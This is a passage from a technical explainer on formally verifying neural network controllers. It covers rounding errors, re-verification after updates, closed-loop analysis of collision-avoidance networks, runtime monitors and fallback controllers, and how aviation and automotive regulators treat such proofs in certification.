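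Deliberate manipulation is mainly a concern for people who receive a network from someone else. A regulator or customer may have a supplier who wants to hide a fault, and a developer may have started from weights that a third party published. For them, a small safety margin based on typical rounding errors is not enough.

### Margins, whole numbers and fixed environments

The simplest remedy is to prove a stricter property than the product needs. If the heating power must stay below 2 kilowatts, the engineers can prove that it stays below 1.9. They can choose the margin by running the deployed program and the verified file on many inputs and allowing, say, ten times the largest difference between their outputs. This method is reasonable for an honest developer, but it doesn't prove that the margin is large enough for inputs they didn't try.

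Numerical analysis offers a margin that does amount to a proof. For a unit that adds n products, the rounding error is at most about

n × u × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

in whatever order the program adds them. Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding step, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. A unit that adds 1,000 products whose absolute values total 10 is therefore off by at most about 0.0006. A verifier could widen each unit's limits by this amount and carry the error through the later layers.

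This margin would also cover manipulated sums. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ it is about 6, and a verifier that allowed for it would return "unknown" instead of a false proof. But this worst-case margin overstates the error in ordinary networks, and with standard 16-bit numbers u is about 8,000 times larger. The formula also assumes that the program adds up the products directly, but some libraries calculate convolutions by a shortcut, such as Winograd's method, which needs its own error bound.

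In *fixed-point arithmetic*, the program stores every value as a whole number of small steps, for example as multiples of 1/256. Adding these whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total never exceeds the largest number the program can store. Rounding occurs only when the program rescales a product, and the engineers know how large that error can be. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification. The developer has to convert the network first, and the verifier has to model the rounding steps.

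A developer who wants to keep floating-point numbers can instead always run the product with the same processor type, library version, precision and order of operations, and have the verifier follow that order. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions like these about the environment. A flight computer with one processor and certified software may already meet them. A service that spreads its work over many GPUs would probably lose speed, and every library update would require another check.

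### Verifying the code itself

The most direct approach is to verify the program instead of the network file. ONNX files leave out many details of how a program carries out each operation, so Manino and colleagues wrote their test cases in C. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 test cases with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on it.

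On average, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, so about a fifth of the answers they gave were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. They also lacked full support for C's standard mathematical functions, and supplying the code for those functions made little difference.

These tools have to reason about memory and the exact bits of every number as well as the network's behaviour, so each query is much harder. They may still improve, since most did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the first version of the benchmark appeared. The second version is now part of the annual software verification competition.

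For now, a developer could use a software verifier to check that the code for one layer stays within a stated error of the mathematical layer, and a neural network verifier to prove the property with that error included. Software verifiers may still be unable to handle a wide layer. Manino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which software verifiers could not prove that two ways of multiplying matrices agree once the inputs were larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

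### After the network changes

Proofs do not carry over to a network that has been retrained, or changed in smaller ways such as fine-tuning or quantisation. *Fine-tuning* continues training on new data and usually changes many weights slightly. *Quantisation* rounds the weights so that the network runs faster or on cheaper hardware.

Suppose the engineers have proved that the heating power never exceeds 2 kilowatts, and then round the controller's thresholds to the nearest half degree. The threshold at 30.2 degrees becomes 30, and those at 30.3 and 30.4 both become 30.5. No threshold moves by more than 0.2 degrees, but the power now climbs to 5 kilowatts at 30.5 degrees and stays there at every higher temperature.

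Some of the earlier work is still useful:

| From the old verification | What to do for the new network |
|---|---|
| Property files | Run them again, if the inputs and outputs still mean the same |
| Counterexamples | Try each one first; if it still violates the property, the query is settled |
| The list of splits | Start from the same splits, but calculate new limits for every case |
| Learned conflicts | Discard them, because the new weights may make an impossible combination possible |
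| UNSAT answers | Prove them again |

Reusing the splits is sound when the network keeps its structure, because each ReLU is still either active or inactive. In 2023 Shubham Ugare and three colleagues built a verifier called IVAN on this idea. They reported that it checked updated networks 2.4 times as fast as verifying them from scratch on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. These savings are useful, but if the first proof took months, a similar speedup would still leave each re-check taking weeks or longer.

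VNN-LIB 2.0 also lets a developer prove that an update changed the controller's output only slightly. If the old controller's output never exceeds 1 kilowatt and the new controller's output never differs from it by more than 0.5 kilowatts, the new output never exceeds 1.5 kilowatts. One such proof could extend several properties of the old controller to the new one for the same inputs, provided the old controller satisfied each with enough margin. The 2026 competition had a benchmark of 50 queries about ACAS Xu networks with matching structures, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them, 46 with proofs. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear how large a difference the properties allowed.

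Another option is to allow for updates in the original proof. The latest version of NNV can treat the weights as ranges instead of fixed numbers, so a single proof covers every network whose weights stay within those ranges. Wide ranges loosen the computed limits on the network's output, so this suits small adjustments better than retraining.

Many quantised programs round the values passed between layers as well as the weights, so a proof for the rounded weights in exact arithmetic leaves out the rounding between layers. The query has to include that rounding, and the verifier has to support an operation such as the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number. PyRAT's developers list floor among the functions it supports.

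### Tying a proof to a build

A developer and a verification team can connect a proof to a particular release as follows:

1. Freeze the release. For the network, the surrounding code and the libraries, record a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anything in a file changes. Note the compiler settings and the hardware too.
2. Extract the weights from the release itself and build the verifier's file from them. A training checkpoint may differ, because export tools often merge layers or round numbers.
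3. Run the release and the verifier's file on the same inputs, using the product's hardware. Include the edges of the allowed ranges and inputs close to a decision threshold.
4. Choose a margin for rounding, record whether it comes from a proof or from measurements, and include it in the property.
5. Run the verifier, and check its certificates if it produces them. If it doesn't, repeat the most important queries with a verifier that shares none of its code.
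6. Replay every counterexample on the release. If one fails to reproduce, find out why before dismissing it.
7. Store the hashes with the property files, verifier versions, settings and answers, and list any queries that timed out.
8. Have the product compare its own files with the recorded hashes when it starts. If a hash has changed, treat the affected properties as unproved until someone has repeated the relevant steps.

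## From a proven network to a safe system

A proof tied to a release still covers only one output at a time. A controller's output changes the state of the machine it steers, which changes the controller's next input. A series of outputs can therefore lead the machine into danger even if each one satisfies its property.

### A correct controller that overheats the room

The retrained heating controller, y = max(0, 20 − x), keeps the heating off at every temperature from 25 to 35 degrees. Suppose it sets the power once an hour, and it is 0 degrees outside. Each hour the room temperature falls by a fifth, and each kilowatt adds 2 degrees, so the temperature an hour later is

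x′ = 0.8x + 2y

If the room starts at 10 degrees, the controller sets the heating to 10 kilowatts, and an hour later the room is at 28 degrees. The controller then switches the heating off, as the property requires. The room overheated because of the controller's output at 10 degrees, which the property does not cover.

*Closed-loop verification* adds the equation for the room. One method, forward reachability, repeatedly calculates which outputs the network can give for a set of temperatures, then which temperatures those outputs can lead to. If the room starts between 15 and 17 degrees, y is 20 − x, so x′ is 40 − 1.2x. After an hour the room is between 19.6 and 22 degrees, and after two hours between 16 and 17.6.

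Repeating this covers only the hours that someone calculates. To cover all future time, the engineers need a temperature range that the room cannot leave. The range from 16 to 20.8 degrees works, because whenever the temperature is in this range, the next temperature is too. The room enters this range after two hours and stays there.

An interval calculation, which ignores how power depends on temperature, would give a range of 11.5 to 29.5 degrees after three hours, too wide to prove that the room stays below 25.

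Backward reachability instead starts from the unsafe temperatures and works back to those that lead to them. The room exceeds 25 degrees an hour later only if it is now below 12.5 or above 31.25. Whatever its temperature now, it will not be below 16 an hour later, so it can be below 12.5 only if it starts there. A room that starts between 12.5 and 25 degrees therefore never exceeds 25.

### Following encounters forwards

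Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied the forward method to two systems of their own. VerticalCAS issues advisories to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS issues advisories to turn. Both are modelled on early versions of ACAS X, but their networks have only 125 ReLUs each and are not the ones analysed with Reluplex. The VerticalCAS analysis assumes an intruder in level flight, and HorizontalCAS allows one fixed speed for each aircraft.

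The researchers divided the possible encounters into small cells and used the verifier ReluVal to determine which advisories the network could give in each cell. They assumed that any of these advisories could come from any point in the cell, calculated where the aircraft could be a second later, and marked every cell that the resulting region touched. They repeated this until the marked cells stopped changing or included a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

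| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Verifier queries | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for the queries | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
| Separation proved | 390 feet vertically | 1,046 feet horizontally |

In both cases the marked cells stopped changing without including a collision, so the guarantee has no time limit, but it depends on how the aircraft fly. VerticalCAS remained provably safe when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. The HorizontalCAS proof required exact turns and an intruder flying perfectly straight, and it failed when the researchers relaxed these assumptions slightly. After they retrained the networks to alert more often, the proof held for deviations of 0.2 degrees per second.

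As with the 29.5 degrees in the heating example, a failed proof may reflect only loose limits and not a possible collision.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran analysed the 45 ACAS Xu networks from the Reluplex study. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds, and an intruder that never turns. These assumptions favour the system, so if it still fails, the fault cannot be explained by bad sensors or slow pilots.

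Their method starts from every possible near collision and calculates which situations could have led to it one second earlier. It keeps those in which the networks would have given the advisory needed to produce that outcome, then repeats the step from each of them. If it reaches a situation where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

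Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. This kept the number of situations finite, so they could run the network on each rounded state instead of using a verifier. Because rounding can change an advisory, they replayed each dangerous encounter on the original networks and used finer rounding if the encounter turned out to be safe.

The first search, over all the speeds the system was designed for, usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, and the two collide even though the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turns it back. A third lasts 159 seconds and goes wrong near the end, when the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the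 intruder's bearing passes directly behind the aircraft, so the network's input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

They did obtain a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof applies to the system with rounding, so a developer would have to build the same rounding into the product. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a collision.

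Random simulation would have given a misleading picture of these faults. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal assumptions. The average number of collisions per batch was 17 with both aircraft at the same altitude and 0.07 with changing altitudes. The fastest aircraft in any simulated collision was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found collisions at 882 and 964. An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

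The backward method is also fast. At HorizontalCAS's fixed speeds it took 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, which can amount to about two processor-hours. The forward analysis took 227 processor-hours, but its proof also covers networks without rounding.

### How the collisions fit with the Reluplex proofs

None of these collisions contradicts the properties that Katz and colleagues proved. Property 3, for example, requires the network to command some turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It does not require the turn to be in a useful direction or to come early enough, and the next advisory may reverse the turn. The property also applies only within a range of distances that two aircraft flying head-on, at the highest speeds the networks cover, cross in less than a second. Julian and Kochenderfer, who were on the Reluplex team, call such properties "sanity checks".

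Single-output properties can guarantee safety if engineers derive them from the physics. For the heating controller, the temperature an hour later must be between 12.5 and 25 degrees, which means

6.25 − 0.4x ≤ y ≤ 12.5 − 0.4x

If an ordinary verifier proves this for every x from 12.5 to 25, the room's temperature can never leave that range. The condition for the car in a crosswind, which the Vehicle tool translated into queries, works the same way.

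Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, automate much of this. They start from a *control envelope*, which describes the actions allowed in each situation, and a proof that any controller taking only those actions is safe for all time. Their software turns the envelope into queries about the network. For vertical collision avoidance, they used an existing envelope and so did not have to repeat the work on the physics.

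They applied the method to eight VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs each, for intruders in level flight. Two were proven safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six gave unsafe advice in some regions, and the software took about four to five and a half hours per network to map all of those regions. In one case, a pilot is following an instruction to climb when the network reverses it, and a near collision occurs six seconds later.

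Julian and Kochenderfer had proved VerticalCAS safe, but for smaller networks and under different assumptions. They followed encounters from the moment the system begins to issue alerts. Teuber and colleagues considered every situation in which the envelope still guarantees a way out, which may include some that good earlier advice would have prevented. They also left out "clear of conflict" advisories, so even their two positive results do not cover every advisory the networks can give.

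### What closed-loop tools managed in 2026

Closed-loop verifiers have an annual competition separate from VNN-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows three of the tools on six tasks. It leaves out the fourth, immrax, which submitted results for only six tasks in all.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
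|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches its target height in 5 seconds | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | unknown |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | proved, 7 min | proved, 2 min | not proved |
| Same robot, training for robustness | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Aeroplane stays within limits for 2 seconds | violated, 7 s | violated, 6 s | violated, 2 s |
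| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit for 40 seconds | unknown | no result | unknown |

Together, the tools settled nearly every problem except the spacecraft, although CORA's developers had to cut each starting range to 40% of its width before the tool could prove that a cart would balance a pole. The networks are small, with no more than 1,000 units and five hidden layers. Most of the guarantees last for seconds, and the results are almost the same as in 2025. A developer who can easily verify a network with α,β-CROWN may still be unable to verify the closed loop, because errors in the bounds build up with every control step.

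The robot results suggest that training for robustness can help here too. Other results depended on how the tools modelled the system. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum to the required position in time, but immrax, which models the network as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, found a violation. A developer therefore has to check that the timing in the model matches the timing in the product.

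The pilot's behaviour mattered just as much in the competition's VerticalCAS task, where an aircraft descends from about 130 feet above an intruder. For a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the allowed accelerations, but both found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

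### What the proofs take for granted

Sensor error is hard to include because the verifier has to consider every state that could produce a given reading. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, ReluVal took about 100 times as long and the proof failed. In many cells the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals.

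A slow pilot causes a similar problem. If the pilot responds three seconds late, VerticalCAS could issue an advisory to descend, then reverse it because the aircraft is still climbing on older advice. Each advisory is reasonable for the aircraft's position at the time, but together they can keep the aircraft near the intruder's altitude. The researchers restored the guarantee by adding a rule outside the network that blocks a second reversal.

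Other components can also invalidate a proof about two aircraft. With several intruders, ACAS X combines the scores for each encounter to choose one advisory, so the pilot may receive a different advisory from the one in the proof. Avoiding one intruder may bring the aircraft closer to another. The engineers would have to verify the rule that combines the scores, using a model that includes all the aircraft.

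### Monitors and fallback controllers

If a proof covers only some conditions, the product can check whether those conditions still hold. The Simplex architecture is the usual design for this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

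The heating controller could have a monitor that checks whether the room is between 12.5 and 25 degrees. Below 12.5, a simple thermostat takes over and supplies 5 kilowatts, which cannot bring the room above 20 degrees within the hour. Above 25, the thermostat keeps the heating off.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes *shielding*, which changes a dangerous output without replacing the controller. In a room at 10 degrees, a shield would reduce the network's 10 kilowatts to 8.5, so that the room reaches exactly 25 degrees. Teuber and colleagues' method already needs a formula for the allowed actions, and a developer could use the same formula as a shield for a network that fails verification.

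The monitor has to intervene while the safe controller can still recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that this restricts the main controller. If engineers can prove recovery only from a small region, the monitor has to intervene often, even when the network is performing well. Their design for mobile robots has several safe controllers and calculates the recovery region for current conditions, which restricts the main controller less. In their tests, it kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

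### Collision avoidance with a table behind the network

In collision avoidance, the lookup table that the networks imitate can serve as the fallback, which is an unusual advantage. The networks need it most in dangerous encounters. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched 92 to 99% of the entries for "clear of conflict" but only 57 to 70% of those that call for a turn. Some of the gap may come from changes made to the tables after the networks were trained, and a weak turn in place of a strong one also counts as a mismatch. Still, high overall accuracy is clearly weak evidence of good performance in dangerous encounters, since most entries don't call for a turn.

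A *Safety Net* keeps the network and stores the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built one each for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS by running the networks on every point in the tables and storing the errors.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Points the networks got right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
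| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every grid point even if the network is poor, because a worse network only needs more corrections. During flight, the software rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point, while the original tables interpolate, so the two may give different advice between grid points. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* describes an earlier design that used DeepPoly, Reluplex and another verifier to check whole regions between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude.

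A real product would need much larger tables. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 in their horizontal version. Proving that a network agrees with a table also doesn't show that the table is safe. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe. A network that copied it perfectly would have had the same faults.

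Boniol and colleagues compress the tables into binary decision diagrams instead of a network. The diagrams store repeated patterns of decisions only once and reproduce every advisory exactly, but they leave out the scores that ACAS X uses when there are several intruders. A developer with a complete table should consider this kind of compression before trying to verify a network.

### What a monitor can miss

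A monitor can check only the measurements it receives. Suppose the heating controller's thermometer sticks at 15 degrees. The controller supplies 5 kilowatts every hour, and the room warms from 15 degrees to 22, then 27.6, and eventually almost 50. The monitor receives a reading of 15 each time, well inside the proved range, and never intervenes. It could catch this fault by also comparing each reading with the predicted temperature, since 5 kilowatts should have brought the room to 22 degrees. A small, steady error in the readings might still pass as normal variation.

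A backup component helps only if it doesn't fail in the same way as the original. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate components remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in systems that learn from data. It recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, and applies the idea to perception as well as control. If a camera network overlooks a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the network's list of detected objects won't brake for that pedestrian.

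Checking whether an input falls within the limits of a proof is also much harder for images than for a few physical quantities. Each of Elbit's wildfire proofs starts from one recorded background, and a new flight would almost never produce exactly the same pixels, so a monitor that accepted only images covered by the proofs would reject nearly everything the detector receives.

Sometimes the monitor works but no fallback can guarantee safety. An aircraft has to keep flying, so it cannot fall back on switching off as a heating system can. Julian and Kochenderfer note that their method cannot guarantee separation from an intruder at least as fast and manoeuvrable as the aircraft, because such an intruder could chase it into a collision.

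## Using the results in certification and release decisions

Someone has to decide whether a system goes into service, even if no design can guarantee safety in every encounter. This may be the developer's own safety board, a customer, or an authority such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They will receive a list of queries with an answer beside each. The aircraft networks show why they can't simply count UNSAT answers as passes and all other answers as failures.

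### What the ACAS Xu team did with its answers

Reluplex proved property 3 for 42 of the 45 networks, meaning that they never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues left out the other three, which handle encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 60, 80 or 100 seconds. They presumably did this deliberately, since two aircraft about to pass at different altitudes have little reason to turn.

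The property has been proved for only 42 of the 45 networks, which limits what anyone can claim about the whole system. The system has to choose one network for each encounter. If vertical separation will last another 50 seconds, it has to round to 40 or 60. If the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the proof covers the network for 40 seconds but not the one for 60. A claim about the system therefore needs the 42 proofs, the rule for choosing a network, and a reason why the other three don't need the property.

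Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it, and the team judged this acceptable. Katz and colleagues explain that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may advise a turn for a distant intruder if the last advisory was a turn.

This explanation is only partly convincing. The intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, and the aircraft would take about 44 seconds to meet even at the highest speeds allowed, so an unnecessary turn is probably more of a nuisance than a danger. But the bias explains only why the previous advisory scores well. In a violation of property 2, all four turns score better than "clear of conflict", including those in the opposite direction to the previous turn.

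The team could have turned its explanation into a new property and checked, on the 35 networks, that the best advisory is always either "clear of conflict" or the previous one. Property 8 is almost the same requirement for one network in a different situation, and that network violates it. Once a counterexample is found, people can easily decide that the property was never needed. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand who may waive a property, and should record the reason for each waiver and any property that replaces the waived one.

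For property 8, the team compared the counterexample with the lookup table that the network is supposed to imitate. They gave different advisories, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so the team planned to retrain the network. This comparison is useful whenever a reference exists. If the table had given the same advisory, retraining on it would not have helped, and the team would have had to raise the problem with the table's designers. Because properties 1 to 4 also cover this network, the team would have to check all five properties again after retraining.

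Later verifiers resolved Reluplex's five timeouts by proving property 1 for four networks and finding a counterexample to property 7. Someone who counted the timeouts as passes in 2017 would have approved a network that can advise a strong turn despite a large vertical separation, and someone who counted them as failures would have rejected four networks that satisfied property 1. A decision-maker who can't wait for a better verifier can limit the product to the conditions that the proofs cover, or rely on other evidence for the rest and say so.

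A counterexample to an agreed requirement can be enough to stop a release, but approving a release always takes more than a proof, because a proof doesn't show whether the requirement was the right one.

### Why "66% certified" is not a safety figure

For image networks, developers often report the share of test images for which a verifier proved local robustness. Suppose a brochure states that 66% of 1,000 test images are certified. The full results, rounded from one of the certified-training networks described earlier, might be:

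| Images | Result |
|---|---|
| 660 | correct, and the verifier proved that no allowed change alters the answer |
| 66 | correct, but the verifier timed out |
| 109 | correct, but some allowed change alters the answer |
| 165 | wrong before any change |

The share of images left uncertified, 34%, is not necessarily the network's failure rate, which depends on how the inputs are altered. The network gets 16.5% of the unaltered images wrong. An attacker who always finds the worst allowed change could make it fail on at least 27.4% of the images, and on 34% if every query that timed out has a counterexample. If only one allowed change in a million causes an error on the 109 vulnerable images, random noise will hardly ever produce such a change, and the failure rate will stay close to 16.5%.

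The 66% depends on the mix of test images, so it is not the probability that the product is safe in use either. Suppose half the images were taken by day, with 80% certified, and half at night, with 52% certified, for an average of 66%. If 90% of the images in use were taken by day, the certified share would be about 77%. If 90% were taken at night, it would be about 55%. Even with the right mix, a sample of 1,000 images leaves an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points either way.

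The proofs cover only the 660 images and images very close to them, and the camera will almost never record one of those 660 again. The 66% figure estimates the chance that a verifier could certify a new image from the same source if someone ran the query. It also weights all mistakes equally, although confusing two kinds of lorry may not matter, while overlooking a stop sign could kill someone unless the next frame or another sensor corrects the error in time.

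Leaving out the timeouts makes such a figure more misleading. On the blur property for Elbit's wildfire detector, Refaeli and colleagues obtained proofs for 27% of the backgrounds and counterexamples for 11%, with 62% unsettled, so the property holds for between 27% and 89% of them. Among the settled queries alone, the share is 72%. But proofs took far longer than counterexamples, so the settled queries are not a random sample, and the 72% can't be applied to the rest. Refaeli and colleagues publish all three counts, and other developers should too.

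### Where a proof fits in a safety case

The people who approve a system need an argument that connects the evidence to the decision. Engineers call this an assurance case, or a safety case if the argument is about safety. NCC Group (2024), a security company, defines it as documented evidence that gives "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is dependable enough for a particular application and environment. The document helps the people involved reach agreement and records their reasoning. A common way to write one is to break the main claim into smaller claims and attach evidence to each.

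For the heating controller, the main claim might be that a room starting between 12.5 and 25 degrees never exceeds 25. A simplified case would look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Between 12.5 and 25 degrees, the network's output stays within the safe limits | a proof |
| The equation behind those limits describes the real room | measurements in several houses |
| The thermometer is accurate enough | laboratory tests, and a comparison of each reading with the predicted temperature |
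| A thermostat takes over if the room leaves the range | tests of the monitor |
| The product runs the network that the engineers verified | file hashes and a comparison of outputs |
| The list leaves out nothing important | simulations, trials and records from customers |

The proof supports only the first claim, and the main claim can be false even if the proof is correct. Suppose the thermometer reads 0.1 degrees too low, so a room at 12.6 degrees registers as 12.5. The controller supplies 7.5 kilowatts, the most the property allows at 12.5 degrees, and an hour later the room is at 25.08. The monitor doesn't intervene, because 12.5 is inside the range. The engineers could fix this by measuring the largest likely thermometer error and proving a stricter property that allows for it.

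A rough calculation shows when a proof is worth paying for. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of each of the six claims and the doubts are independent. The assessor can then be about 94.1% sure of all six together, and a proof that makes the first claim practically certain raises this only to 95.1%. If the assessor had been just 80% sure of the first claim, the same proof would have raised the total from 76% to 95%. Real doubts are seldom independent or so easy to put into numbers, but a proof clearly helps most when the network's behaviour is the weakest part of the case. If the main doubt is about another part, such as the thermometer, the money is better spent there.

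Testing and field data also cover the real sensors, the real building and situations nobody thought to describe, which a proof cannot. A proof also makes field data more informative. If the engineers have proved a property and a customer's records contain a violation, the cause must be an error in the verifier, a difference between the product and the verified network, or an incorrectly recorded input. Any of these deserves immediate investigation, even if the violation was harmless.

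How much evidence is enough remains unsettled. NASA (2024) listed the kinds of evidence needed for learned components in aircraft. Formal methods supply one of several kinds, and the researchers did not say what combination would be enough.

### How much trust a certificate deserves

Proof is the strongest evidence available for a narrow claim about a network because it covers every allowed input. Ladner and colleagues write that formal guarantees in safety-critical applications "are essential for certification and reliability". Their view, as researchers who build and compare verifiers, goes beyond what regulators currently ask for.

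People may trust the word "verified" more than the proved property justifies. Bak and Tran found simulated collisions in the same family of networks for which Reluplex had proved several properties. The proofs were correct, but someone who knew only that the networks had passed formal verification would have been badly misled. A certificate might also lead a customer to test less, or a developer to choose properties because they are easy to prove.

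Both views can be right, because one concerns the proof and the other concerns how people describe it. Consider two summaries of the blur results for Elbit's detector:

- "The wildfire detector has undergone formal verification."
- "For 548 of 2,011 recorded backgrounds, the detector's second network raises the alarm for every fire position, blur and intensity within confidential limits, as simulated by another network. For 212 backgrounds it can miss a fire within those limits, and 1,251 remain unsettled."

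The first statement is accurate but nearly useless to a buyer. The second is too long for a brochure, but a buyer can use it to decide what to ask next. An authority that accepts proofs could require a statement like the second, with the exact property files attached, and treat the first as advertising.

### What EASA accepts so far

EASA has looked at neural network proofs more closely than most regulators. In April 2023 it completed a study with Collins Aerospace called "Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance" (ForMuLA). Learning assurance is the agency's term for the evidence that a developer has trained and checked a model properly. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help assess whether a model is stable, robust and consistent with its intended behaviour, and the agency's guidance asks developers to show all three.

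The study's test case was the bearing-life estimator described earlier. Maintenance crews have more time to notice a mistake in its output than a pilot has when following a steering command. EASA does not recommend a particular tool and lists scalability as an unsolved problem.

In slides for Collins, Cofer describes the outcome more ambitiously, presenting formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for key certification objectives, validated by EASA, and mentioning the company's position as a technology leader. A means of compliance is a way for an applicant to show that it meets a rule. The word "anticipated" matters because the objectives came from guidance, and there was not yet a binding rule to comply with.

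EASA took the idea further in MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning. The *MLEAP final deliverable* explains that the project aimed to recommend methods and tools for the different requirements on a learned component. EASA's project page describes formal methods as an efficient means of meeting objectives in its guidance, and lists drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu among the project's three test cases. These documents suggest that a developer could offer EASA a proof as evidence, but they do not require anyone to do so.

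EASA is still preparing binding rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also opened a ten-week consultation on new guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to more autonomous systems.

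In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects for AI systems, including clear requirements, verification, robustness testing, control over which version is in use, and monitoring in service. The list does not name formal proof. But EASA also suggests asking applicants how they verified that a model is robust and performs well on new data, and a proof could be part of the answer.

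In the same paper, EASA wants an AI-based tool to be qualified, meaning formally checked as reliable enough for its purpose, if an organisation uses it in safety-related work and nobody independently checks its output. Most verifiers are not AI, but aviation has long applied a similar rule to ordinary software tools, so this could cause trouble for developers who rely on a verifier. Qualifying α,β-CROWN would be difficult because it is a large research program that changes every year. Qualifying a small program that checks its certificates would be much easier. Certificates may therefore matter more for approval than in research, where teams often manage without them.

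### The joint aviation standard and the FAA

Aviation authorities usually rely on industry standards for the details. Two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The committee had aimed to finish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents should follow in June 2027.

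*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by SAE International and EUROCAE from an August 2025 meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the seventh draft of their standard. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards, and it applies only up to development assurance level C. Aviation uses these levels to match the strictness of development to the possible harm, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Level C, the middle of the scale, is for failures with "major" effects. The developer of a network that steers aircraft away from collisions would have trouble arguing that the effects of its failure could be no worse than major.

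The slides describe a performance-based approach, stating that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", and don't mention formal proof. Under this approach, a developer might have to use representative tests to show that an error rate stays below some limit. A proof about one region of inputs could support the argument but could not establish the error rate. The draft had already attracted about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot, so the final text may differ.

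The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and plans instead of detailed requirements. The agency wants to learn from individual projects before it sets general standards. When an applicant proposes something that existing rules don't cover, the applicant and the agency can record the problem and the agreed solution in an "issue paper". A developer could propose a proof there as part of its evidence, though the roadmap does not require one.

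### Road vehicles and general standards

The main document on AI safety for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. Manufacturers who follow it build an assurance argument for their AI components, and they can include proofs in that argument alongside tests and other evidence. The specification is voluntary and does not generally require formal proof.

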